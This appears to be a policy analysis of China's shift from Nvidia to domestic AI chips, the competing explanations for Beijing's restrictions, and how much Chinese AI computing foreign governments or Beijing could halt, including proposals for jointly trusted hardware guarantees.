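The people close to the CAC who spoke to Chen described a fear of what Washington might do. That fear would make sense even if the H20 contained no switch, since Nvidia controls the firmware and has to obey American law. An official responsible for a power grid could reasonably refuse such a chip without proof of a switch, because using a slower Chinese chip would waste some time and money, while a shutdown in a crisis could do far more harm. Wang and Delach surveyed Chinese commentary on the H200 in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* and found security among the main objections to buying it. If fear drove policy, we would expect officials to have barred sensitive users first and to have cared little whether a Chinese chip was as fast.

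David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was refusing H200s "because they want to prop up and subsidize Huawei", according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. A Taipei Times column had argued in August 2025 that Chinese authorities were fanning security fears to buy time for Huawei to catch up.

In a more flattering version of this case, Chinese writers argue that domestic chipmakers need customers who will find faults, adapt software and pay for the next design, and that every Nvidia order takes some of that business away. Wang and Delach report that People's Daily published an interview in July 2025 warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers. Yang and Tong argue that Chinese engineers prefer CUDA so strongly that regulators had to order companies to stop buying Nvidia hardware. If this explanation is right,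 the limits should be tightest where a good Chinese substitute exists.

Other analysts saw the policy as a bargaining tactic. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group suggested in September 2025 that Beijing might be rejecting the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D to create an opening to negotiate for stronger chips. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis called the move a likely tactic in wider talks that included tariffs. Newsio's *Cold shoulder* (2025), a CNBC article, quotes both. Beijing had some reason to think pressure worked, since Rhodium Group interpreted Washington's reversal on the H20 as an implicit admission that China had leverage. If bargaining explains the policy, officials should change it mostly around trade talks and summits, and ease it after winning a concession.

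The last explanation is that American export bans had already made dependence on Nvidia too risky. Huo Jianguo, the former head of a Chinese trade research institute, takes this view, and so does Nvidia, which told Bloomberg that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors". Wang and Delach describe how the April 2025 halt in H20 sales left Chinese firms that had built their systems around the chip exposed. In December the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening the controls could not repair the damage to trust. This explanation does not require fear of a hidden switch, because Washington had repeatedly and openly cut off supply. If it is right, the shift should have begun well before July 2025 and sped up after each new American restriction.

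### Testing the explanations against the record

Officials treated sensitive users more strictly in both the August 2025 guidance on the H20 and the January 2026 conditions for the H200. This would be expected if security concerns drove the policy, but sales to these users were also the easiest to give up. *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* (Saari, 2025) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying in the summer of 2025 that China would not rely on American chips for government operations, just as the US government would not rely on Chinese ones.

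The approvals for large private companies fit much less well with a fear of remote shutdown. In January 2026 officials reportedly let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s, even though a foreign shutdown of those chips would disrupt services used across the country. None of the reported measures required private companies to remove the H20s they were already running. Officials who feared a shutdown might still have sensibly accepted the risk where China most needed computing power, but that would mean they put this need ahead of the fear.

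The exception for university laboratories is easier to defend on security grounds, because a laboratory that lost its chips would lose little more than some experiments. This reasoning does not apply to Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and contracted for access to H200 servers that same month. Officials either did not enforce the security rule there or did not know about the contracts.

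Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains more of the details than fear of a shutdown does. Regulators stopped purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D after comparing its performance with that of Chinese chips, which they would have had no reason to do if security were their only concern. In July 2026, they considered allowing H200s for training while steering companies to Chinese processors for inference. Qingyuan Lin, who covers Chinese semiconductors at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the 2025 measures showed "much more confidence" in domestic suppliers.

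The halt on H200 purchases in January 2026 is hard to explain solely as protection for Huawei, because no Chinese chip matched the H200. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Officials interested only in protecting Huawei could have allowed the chips in for training from the start. But they may have needed time to settle the terms, or worried that companies with enough H200s would stop helping Huawei improve its software.

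Fear of a remote shutdown is a poor explanation for the ban on the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card, because losing the use of one would usually be no more than a nuisance to its owner. AI developers who could not get stronger Nvidia chips had also been buying the card, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The ban closed off one way for them to avoid Chinese chips.

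Customs added the card to its banned list on 15 May 2026, while Trump and Huang were in Beijing. The timing of this ban supports the bargaining explanation more than that of any other event. But after the visit, Trump told reporters that China had chosen not to approve H200 purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*.

The timing of Chinese measures is weak evidence because the US and Chinese governments met so often. Their negotiators held talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October 2025, and Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. About three-quarters of the days in those six months fell within two weeks of one of these meetings, so a Chinese measure issued on a random day would probably have looked timed to coincide with the talks.

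Beijing's actions after it won a concession are better evidence of whether it was only bargaining. If it rejected the H20 to get a stronger chip, it succeeded in December 2025, when Trump offered the H200. Beijing then discussed quotas, paused orders and stopped shipments at customs. Reports of the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers also appeared within days of the meeting between Trump and Xi, when a negotiator might have been expected to ease off. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but when restrictions continue after every concession, it is hard to tell a bargaining tactic from a policy. In September 2025, analysts interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *China's US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* (2025) thought Beijing wanted leverage but warned Washington not to assume that this was all it wanted.

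Events before July 2025 favour export bans as the explanation for the switch. Huawei's estimated share of the Chinese market doubled in the two years to 2025. The state set up its third semiconductor fund in 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it that December. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites people in the industry who said substitution had been building for years.

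Yet export bans had not turned the largest buyers away from Nvidia. In late 2025 Chinese companies ordered some two million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion according to BGR. Export bans can raise demand for a while, because a company that expects to lose its supplier has reason to stock up. Until late 2026, the bans did more to persuade officials to move away from Nvidia than they did to persuade the companies buying chips, and officials had to hold those companies back.

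Chinese officials could have had several motives at once, since a security regulator led the campaign against the H20 and economic officials handled the H200. One agency's security warning could have been sincere and also useful to other agencies.

### Fear of a shutdown compared with fear of losing supply

Saari offers a simple rule for when a Chinese company will leave Nvidia. Let *G* be the advantage of Nvidia's chips over Chinese ones, *T* the cost of moving software to a new platform, and *R* the perceived risk of depending on Nvidia. All three have to be in the same units, such as money. The company switches when

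*G* + *T* < *R*

He argues that American politicians raised *R* in the summer of 2025 with their tracking bills and Lutnick's remark about addiction. In Saari's view, the humiliation finally tipped the balance. (He describes the bills of May 2025 as including potential kill switches, though the Chip Security Act required only location checks from the start.)

The risk *R* combines the risk of losing future supply with the risk that somebody will remotely shut down chips already installed. Washington restricted supply in 2022, 2023, April 2025 and November 2026, whereas nobody is known to have remotely shut down an Nvidia accelerator in China. Most of *R* therefore probably came from the supply risk, though a cautious buyer might still worry about a shutdown if its consequences were bad enough.

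A small extra fear can still matter to a buyer who was already close to switching. A ministry that runs modest models loses little by using slower chips, so its *G* is small. A company training one of China's best models has a large *G* and years of CUDA code, so the same fear would not make it switch. Reports that officials kept H200s away from government users while ByteDance kept trying to buy them fit this pattern fairly well.

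Fear of a shutdown probably sped up the switch to Chinese chips in government offices and other sensitive systems. It also gave officials a respectable public justification for measures they wanted for other reasons. It appears to have had little effect on private companies, which buy most of the chips used to train leading models.

### Why new guidance does not at once produce more chips

Even a large change in demand does not immediately change how many chips Chinese factories make. In an example with invented figures, a country makes 100 accelerators a year and imports another 100 that are just as fast. Its chipmakers sell everything they produce and have a waiting list. Officials then issue guidance that cuts imports to 40.

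| | Before guidance | First year with guidance | Third year with guidance | Third year without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 100 | 100 | 150 | 130 |
| Imported chips | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 190 | 230 |
| Domestic share | 50% | 71% | 79% | 57% |

In the first year the factories are running at full capacity, so output stays at 100. State buyers who can no longer import take chips that private companies would otherwise have bought. The domestic share rises from 50 to 71 percent even though output has not grown, and private companies have far less computing power than before.

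By the third year, assured orders have persuaded investors to pay for new production lines, and output reaches 150 chips a year. Subsidies and foreign export bans would have raised it to 130 anyway, so the guidance added only 20. Suppose officials would have issued most of the same guidance to protect domestic chipmakers, and that guidance alone would have added 15 of those 20. Fear of a shutdown then accounts for the other five.

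As in the first year of the example, a shortage of HBM held back China's output in 2025 and 2026, and Huawei could not fill its orders. In August 2025, less than a month after the summons, the Financial Times reported that Chinese chipmakers aimed to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026. Companies cannot plan that much production in a few weeks. The foreign HBM in many of Huawei's chips had also reached China before the end of 2024. Fear arising from the H20 dispute can therefore have added few chips, if any, to Chinese output in those two years.

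The effect could be larger later in the decade. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have 86 percent of a $67 billion market for AI chips in China in 2030, according to Antena 3. That would be nearly three times their sales of about $21 billion in 2026, which gives chipmakers who trust the forecast good reason to build factories now. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for the chip industry. If fear of a shutdown helped win support for these incentives, some of the chips made in 2028 or 2029 will be due to that fear, though it won't be possible to identify which ones.

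### What buyers and investors say changed their plans

In July 2026 market sources told Liu that Chinese AI companies were buying more domestic chips and that Beijing was pressing them directly to do so. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) also reported that month that companies were moving accelerator spending to domestic suppliers. By then Beijing had been restricting Nvidia purchases for almost a year.

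After Washington restricted overseas computing in November 2026, four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. The story, published in The Straits Times as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, gives the clearest account of companies' own plans. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, and would move most of it if it lost access altogether.

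Tencent might give more of this business to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba would spend more on its own T-Head chips, and ByteDance would spend more on chips it designs itself and on those of Huawei and Cambricon. The companies had not decided how much to spend because they did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the new rule.

The Reuters report attributes the change to American restrictions and does not mention fear of a remote shutdown. Such fear may have influenced the companies even if their sources didn't bring it up. But the same companies had spent the previous year trying to buy as many Nvidia chips as both governments would allow, which would be surprising if they expected the chips to fail in a crisis.

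The shortage of supply also affects their plans. The sources said domestic production could not keep up with demand, and three of them expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow. One said Tencent would spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026. The companies want to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones but will not be able to get enough to replace them all.

Bankers also reacted to the American rule, pausing work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million deal for data-center capacity in Indonesia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, which cited The Information. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the restrictions, together with American firms' efforts to stop Chinese developers from copying their models'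 outputs, amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, thought the restrictions could speed up the adoption of Chinese chips. Both comments appeared in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

Interviews like these cannot measure how much each cause contributed, and neither can Wang and Delach's survey, which sorts published arguments and does not track purchases. A researcher could get a better estimate from procurement records, for example by comparing how quickly sensitive and ordinary users with similar computing needs left Nvidia before and after the summons of 31 July 2025. If fear of a shutdown sped up the switch, the gap between the two groups should have widened after that date.

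Purchases of AMD's accelerators would provide another check, because AMD is also American and faces the same export rules, but the CAC did not accuse it of anything in the summons. A shift from Nvidia to AMD would suggest that buyers believed the specific accusation, while an equal fall in purchases from both would suggest a broader distrust of American suppliers. The November 2025 rule for state-funded data centers applied equally to both companies.

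### Whether selling more Nvidia chips would slow the switch

Huang has long argued that refusing to sell to China forces its companies to develop and improve alternatives, whereas selling keeps them on Nvidia's hardware and software. Sacks made a related case in July 2025. Lowe's *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted the United States to take market share from Huawei. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that before Trump allowed H200 sales, his officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to exporting everything and overwhelming Huawei.

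Supporters of export controls reply that Beijing will build its own industry whatever Nvidia sells, so the sales only give Chinese developers and the Chinese military more computing power in the meantime. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, publicly advised Sacks against selling H200s. In January 2026 his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to license chip exports and bar the most powerful chips from countries of concern, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Chen, who was advising clients rather than campaigning for controls, also expected Beijing to push harder for self-reliance regardless of H20 sales, though he was less accurate in predicting that those sales would remain strong.

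The budget changes of November 2026 support Huang's view of how companies behave, since the buyers turned to Chinese chips when they were losing access to Nvidia's. But his argument assumes that Beijing will let them buy Nvidia's chips when Washington does. Beijing has less reason to allow this now that supporters of the sales have explained on television that the aim is to keep China dependent. Sacks acknowledged the problem within a week of Trump's announcement, saying that taking market share from Huawei had been part of the calculation and that the Chinese government had "figured that out".

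Saari points out that the plan would also require Washington to license better Nvidia chips as Chinese chips improve, to preserve the same advantage. Regulators lost interest in the H20 when they judged Chinese chips comparable. Huawei's 960DT could lead them to lose interest in the H200 too, and Washington would then have to offer Blackwell chips that both parties in Congress want to withhold.

How much Nvidia's sales would slow Chinese chipmakers depends mostly on whether they have spare capacity. As long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, each H200 sold to China adds computing power without displacing an Ascend. Once high-bandwidth memory becomes easier to get, Nvidia could take orders that would have paid for new Chinese factories. Beijing could prevent much of that loss with the quota for Chinese chips it discussed in December 2025.

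## What outside governments could still stop

Chinese companies use Nvidia chips that they rent abroad, foreign chips inside China, and Chinese-made chips. If foreign governments decided that a training run or a deployed AI system in China had become dangerous, and Beijing would not stop it, they could cut off about a quarter of this computing power within days, according to published estimates. All of that quarter comes from the rented chips.

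### Chips rented abroad

A cloud provider can close a customer's account, and whoever runs the building can cut the power. The known overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants are also close together. ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the capacity Epoch AI tracks at such sites. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

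Washington could not simply order a Malaysian company to switch its machines off. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers gives existing providers ninety days to get a licence, and those that fail risk losing future chip exports. Shutting the machines down within days would require help from the Malaysian government, or from owners who would rather lose a Chinese tenant than their supply of Nvidia chips. American companies are easier to persuade. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

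Other governments would have to help too. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Some Chinese customers rent through intermediaries, so nobody has a complete list of these rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents, probably near the low end.

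Whether cutting off rented chips would stop a training run depends on the company. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their leading models partly in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, while DeepSeek stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to train at home, according to a Financial Times report that Jacobs relays in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so a company that had already sent a recent copy to China could continue training there on whatever chips it had.

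### Chips inside China

Nobody has shown that the Nvidia chips in China contain a working off switch, so as far as anyone outside Nvidia can tell, foreign governments already cannot directly shut them down. Nvidia could withhold software updates and repairs. According to ChinaTalk, it would not service large clusters of smuggled chips anyway, and it is unclear how well other engineers could fix them. A cluster without support would gradually lose chips as they failed. Huawei's chips do not depend on Nvidia for updates or repairs.

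The table applies this to the Institute for Progress estimate of 4.6 million H100 equivalents for 2026. It assigns roughly a third of that total to Chinese-made chips, the share given earlier, and the rest to foreign chips inside China.

| Part of the stock | H100 equivalents | Share | What outsiders could stop within days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.1 million | 24% | All of it, if every host and operator cooperated |
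| Nvidia and AMD chips inside China | about 2 million | about 43% | None, as far as is known |
| Chinese-made chips | about 1.5 million | about 33% | None, as far as is known |

The split between the last two rows, legally bought foreign chips and Chinese-made chips, is uncertain. ChinaTalk's count of legally bought foreign chips in April came to only 460,000 H100 equivalents, which would make the Chinese-made share larger. This doesn't change what outside governments could still stop, because they could stop neither group.

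The rented share matters more. ChinaTalk put it at about a fifth in November, while Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research put it at roughly 30 percent, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders could therefore stop 20 to 30 percent if they all cooperated. This assumes that operators can identify their Chinese customers, including those behind intermediaries, and that no government resorts to sabotage.

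Assuming full cooperation is optimistic. ChinaTalk calculates that every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the November rule stops would set back China's access to the most advanced computing by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Its main estimate, a six-month setback, therefore implies that the rule would stop only about half of rented computing. An emergency order that stopped the same share would affect about 12 percent of China's total computing.

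### What the switch to Chinese chips takes away

When a Chinese company replaces an Nvidia H20 with a Huawei Ascend, the US government loses the leverage it had from controlling the supply of Nvidia chips, because the company no longer needs the next one. It also loses the chance to have a kill switch put in that next chip. No one has shown that it could remotely shut down the H20 being replaced.

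Outsiders can cut off a data center in Johor, so moving its work to Inner Mongolia would reduce what they can stop. If Chinese companies moved half of their rented computing to domestic chips, the share that outsiders could stop would fall from 24 to 12 percent. Some of this may happen soon, because the budgets that Tencent is considering shifting to Chinese suppliers in 2027 cover renting Nvidia hardware as well as buying it.

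### Tools, memory and design software

Foreign governments have more power over the factories that make Chinese chips. SMIC prints the Ascend's circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in China, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+.

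The MATCH Act, one of the bills that lawmakers tried to add to the defense bill, would ban sales of the most capable DUV machines to anyone in China. It also names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and officials would normally refuse licences to supply them with spare parts, servicing and technical support, even for machines they already own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Naming the companies is meant to stop them from buying tools for an older factory and later moving those tools to a more advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before Washington imposed its own on their companies.

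A ban on sales alone would work slowly, because CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Ending maintenance would work faster. Yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), though the article gives no source for that figure. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 and the allies refused to cooperate, Washington could act in late May 2027. Yields would then start falling between mid and late 2028.

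Even a serious fall in yield might not limit Huawei much. At the 35 percent yield in the earlier example, the Ascend 950 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 need about 3,600 wafers a month. If poor maintenance doubled the number of defects, the same formula gives a yield of about 12.5 percent, and Huawei would need about 10,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month. SMIC could give Huawei more of these and make fewer phone chips, at least until its machines began to stop. Memory makers have less spare capacity. CXMT also depends on foreign tools and already can't make enough HBM, so a servicing ban would probably hurt Ascend production more by reducing the supply of memory than by reducing the supply of processors.

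The Dutch government called the bill's reach over foreign companies "unacceptable". ASML got a third of its revenue from China in 2025, and its finance chief said a full servicing ban could cost 14 to 15 percent of revenue. China has adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Chinese engineers could also take ASML's machines apart and copy them.

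China is already building its own DUV machines. It planned to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers, according to The Information, as relayed by the Russian technology site CNews. Those 25 machines would be far fewer than the 300 from ASML, and it is unclear how reliably they will work. Still, the threat of losing ASML's service gives Chinese factories a good reason to buy them and help fix their faults.

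The United States has restricted China's access to foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024, so the restrictions have already had most of their effect. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, stopping the remaining smuggling might prevent Huawei from making about 80,000 chips, or roughly 5 percent of its 2026 output.

Restrictions on design software would take longest to have an effect. Once a chip is designed, a factory can keep making it without the design software. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in early 2027, so it has presumably finished most of that design. Losing access to foreign software would mainly delay chips due in 2028 or later, though engineers might keep using the versions they have.

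| Measure | When production would suffer | Effect on accelerators already running |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales of DUV machines | Up to three years later for stockpilers | None |
| End to DUV servicing | 12 to 18 months later | None |
| Tighter control of foreign HBM | Within months, but only slightly | None |
| Ban on design software | Probably years later, with new designs | None |
| Refusal to repair or update Nvidia systems | Does not apply | Gradual losses as parts fail |

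Over several years, the first four measures would leave data centers with fewer replacements for worn-out or obsolete chips. But Huawei made well over half of its recent Ascend computing power in 2026, and those chips could still be running in the 2030s. None of the measures in the table would help stop a training run this week.

### The report that ASML could disable machines in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* gives a full version of the report. Two people said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion.

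The switch reportedly applies to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer circuits than DUV machines. ASML can force a shut-off during the EUV machines' regular servicing and updates. They need maintenance so often that they would also soon stop without ASML's spare parts. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* notes that ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", but he did not describe a remote switch.

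Remotely disabling ASML's machines would not help anyone stop AI computing in China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, and the report does not claim that ASML could remotely disable its DUV machines. Disabling TSMC's machines would cut off the world's main source of advanced chips, including Nvidia's, but accelerators already in data centers would keep running.

The report matters more as evidence about suppliers. If Bloomberg's sources were right, ASML, a Western company, could shut down machines it had sold for more than €200 million each, and had discussed this with its government. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why Nvidia should be different. One answer is that ASML's engineers service each EUV machine throughout its life, which gives them access that Nvidia ordinarily doesn't have to chips it has sold.

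### What Beijing could stop

The Chinese government could stop far more of this computing than foreigners could. About three-quarters of the computing power in the Institute for Progress estimate is inside China, counting both foreign and domestic chips. Beijing could also order Chinese companies to stop using the chips they rent abroad.

Electricity is the simplest means, because state-owned companies run almost all of China's grid. Sichuan province used it against cryptocurrency mining in June 2021, when it told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July. By September it was back above 20 percent, as miners resumed in secret. Large AI data centers would be harder to hide. One campus that opened in Inner Mongolia in August 2026 has a planned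 capacity of two gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

Officials could also act through the companies that run the machines. China's three big telecom operators are state-owned and sell cloud computing. Private cloud companies need telecom licences, and rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a public AI service that breaks the law. RAND describes a national network for sharing data-center capacity, which should also help officials locate large clusters. An order to suspend a chatbot would not necessarily end a training run, so in an emergency officials would probably go to the operator or the power company.

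Outsiders could check some of this from a distance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, rates coarse monitoring of power use as possible today and notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. If a campus stopped giving off heat, that would be good evidence that Beijing had kept its word. But if it kept running, power use alone could not show whether it was training an AI model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate.

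Any such halt would need Beijing's consent. Chinese leaders have reasons to fear an AI system that nobody can control, but they would want evidence of the danger and some assurance that American companies would stop as well. If they refused, sabotage would be the only direct method left. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening to disrupt them, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Sabotage would work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. But bombing a Chinese data center could start a war between nuclear powers, and a cyberattack might fail or spread.

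### Chips that both sides could trust

The more reliable a kill switch in Nvidia's chips was, the more reason Beijing would have to keep those chips out, which would limit the switch's usefulness as a seemingly safer alternative to sabotage. As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese companies would buy 500,000 ordinary Nvidia accelerators a year but only 100,000 with an American-controlled switch. Washington would gain the power to stop 100,000 chips but lose its supply leverage over the buyers of the other 400,000. If Beijing banned the chips altogether, Washington would gain nothing. Chips sold before the switch was introduced also wouldn't have it.

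Some researchers have therefore looked for a mechanism that neither government controls alone. The most developed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the instructions and data going in and out. The processor could prove to outsiders what the AI chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

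*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, sets out what rival countries would need before they could trust such a device. They would first have to agree on a design. Adapting an existing security chip would be quickest, but commercial products rarely have to withstand a hostile state. Open designs would help, though an expert can hide a weakness in a published design, as some cryptographers suspect the NSA did with the encryption standard Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie think very suspicious states might accept only a new, jointly developed design with a justification for every choice.

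Countries that could not work together might each supply a guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so an American backdoor would be useless unless the Chinese processor had the same one. Each bloc could also make one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of security from, say, 5 percent of the device's cost to 10 percent.

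They reject a simpler arrangement in which each bloc makes the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. The CAC said it feared the same thing from Nvidia.

A trusted design would not be enough, because a factory could secretly change it. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors from each bloc in the factories, independent tests of every guarantee processor and detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If somebody slipped *n* altered devices into production, the chance of examining at least one would be

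1 − 0.999^*n*

Sampling would have a 63 percent chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices had been altered, but only about a 10 percent chance if 100 had. It would therefore be fairly good at exposing a plan to build a large secret cluster but poor at catching a few altered devices, and a single one might be enough to steal a powerful model. Customers would also receive devices at random, so a cheat could not easily collect the altered ones.

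The agreement would also need a registry of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centers, because a country could otherwise train a dangerous model on chips without the mechanism. China would have millions of such chips by the time flexHEGs were ready. SMIC would have to admit American inspectors and TSMC would have to admit Chinese ones, and both companies would resist for fear of losing trade secrets.

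Joint control also leaves open what happens when the two governments disagree. If chips ran only while both governments kept renewing their permission, either could stop both countries' chips. Each would then be exposed to a foreign shutdown, which Beijing wants to avoid. If chips stopped only when both governments agreed, Beijing could veto a halt, as it can now. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that change only when the approving parties agree, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. That would reduce the risk of abuse, but an emergency not covered by the baseline rules would still require negotiation.

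None of these mechanisms is ready, and Ansari finds that the ones most needed to verify a treaty, such as reliable on-chip meters and built-in enforcement, are the least mature. Ansari relies on the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years to put the hardware in enough data centers. Counting from Ansari's paper in April 2026, the hardware would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor could be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

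The delay matters because hardware controls are easier while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this period may last about as long as the development work. Each year that Huawei and CXMT expand makes an agreement with Nvidia alone less useful, so Chinese manufacturers would have to join from the start. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of hardware that nobody can break. That is more realistic against a state with good laboratories, but it provides evidence of a violation without stopping it.

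### The argument for keeping Chinese companies on rented chips

Chinese companies rent data centers abroad on contracts of five to seven years, even though they know a foreign government could cut off their access. Some people therefore argue that Washington should let them keep renting there.

As Tan explains the argument, the United States could use cloud controls quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it "can pull this lever only once". Using the controls early would give up that option for a small immediate gain and push Beijing to build its own chips faster. American cloud providers also have the technical ability to monitor their customers' work, and US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information about foreigners abroad from these providers. Tan thinks this may be why Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries.

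ByteDance and Alibaba's applications for chips abroad show what such a policy would involve. The companies sought 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Based on the Institute for Progress total, approval would have raised China's computing power by about a quarter and the share of that power within reach of foreign governments from 24 to about 39 percent. Washington would have had more to shut down in an emergency, but it would have helped Chinese companies build stronger models in the meantime.

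Supporters of the restrictions don't think that tradeoff is worthwhile. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese developers need American help to stay only about six months behind the best American models. If so, cutting off rented chips now would make a dangerous model less likely to appear in China soon. Keeping the cutoff in reserve also helps only if the dangerous work is on rented chips when the emergency comes. A company that expected to be cut off could train some models in Johor and keep its most sensitive projects in China.

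Some evidence now supports the reply that the power works only once. Within about two weeks of the November rule taking effect, China's three largest buyers were planning to shift spending to domestic chips. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, with two hours of performance data from live use. Other companies can now copy that work. But DeepSeek had been adapting its software for Huawei's chips long before the rule, so the rule cannot explain most of that work.

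Washington might be able to cut off rented capacity more than once, because Chinese chipmakers cannot replace all of it in 2027 and many companies would go back to renting if Washington let them. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and has not published its criteria, so it could approve enough to keep some companies renting abroad. But a company considering a seven-year lease would have to trust the next two administrations to keep renewing the licence.
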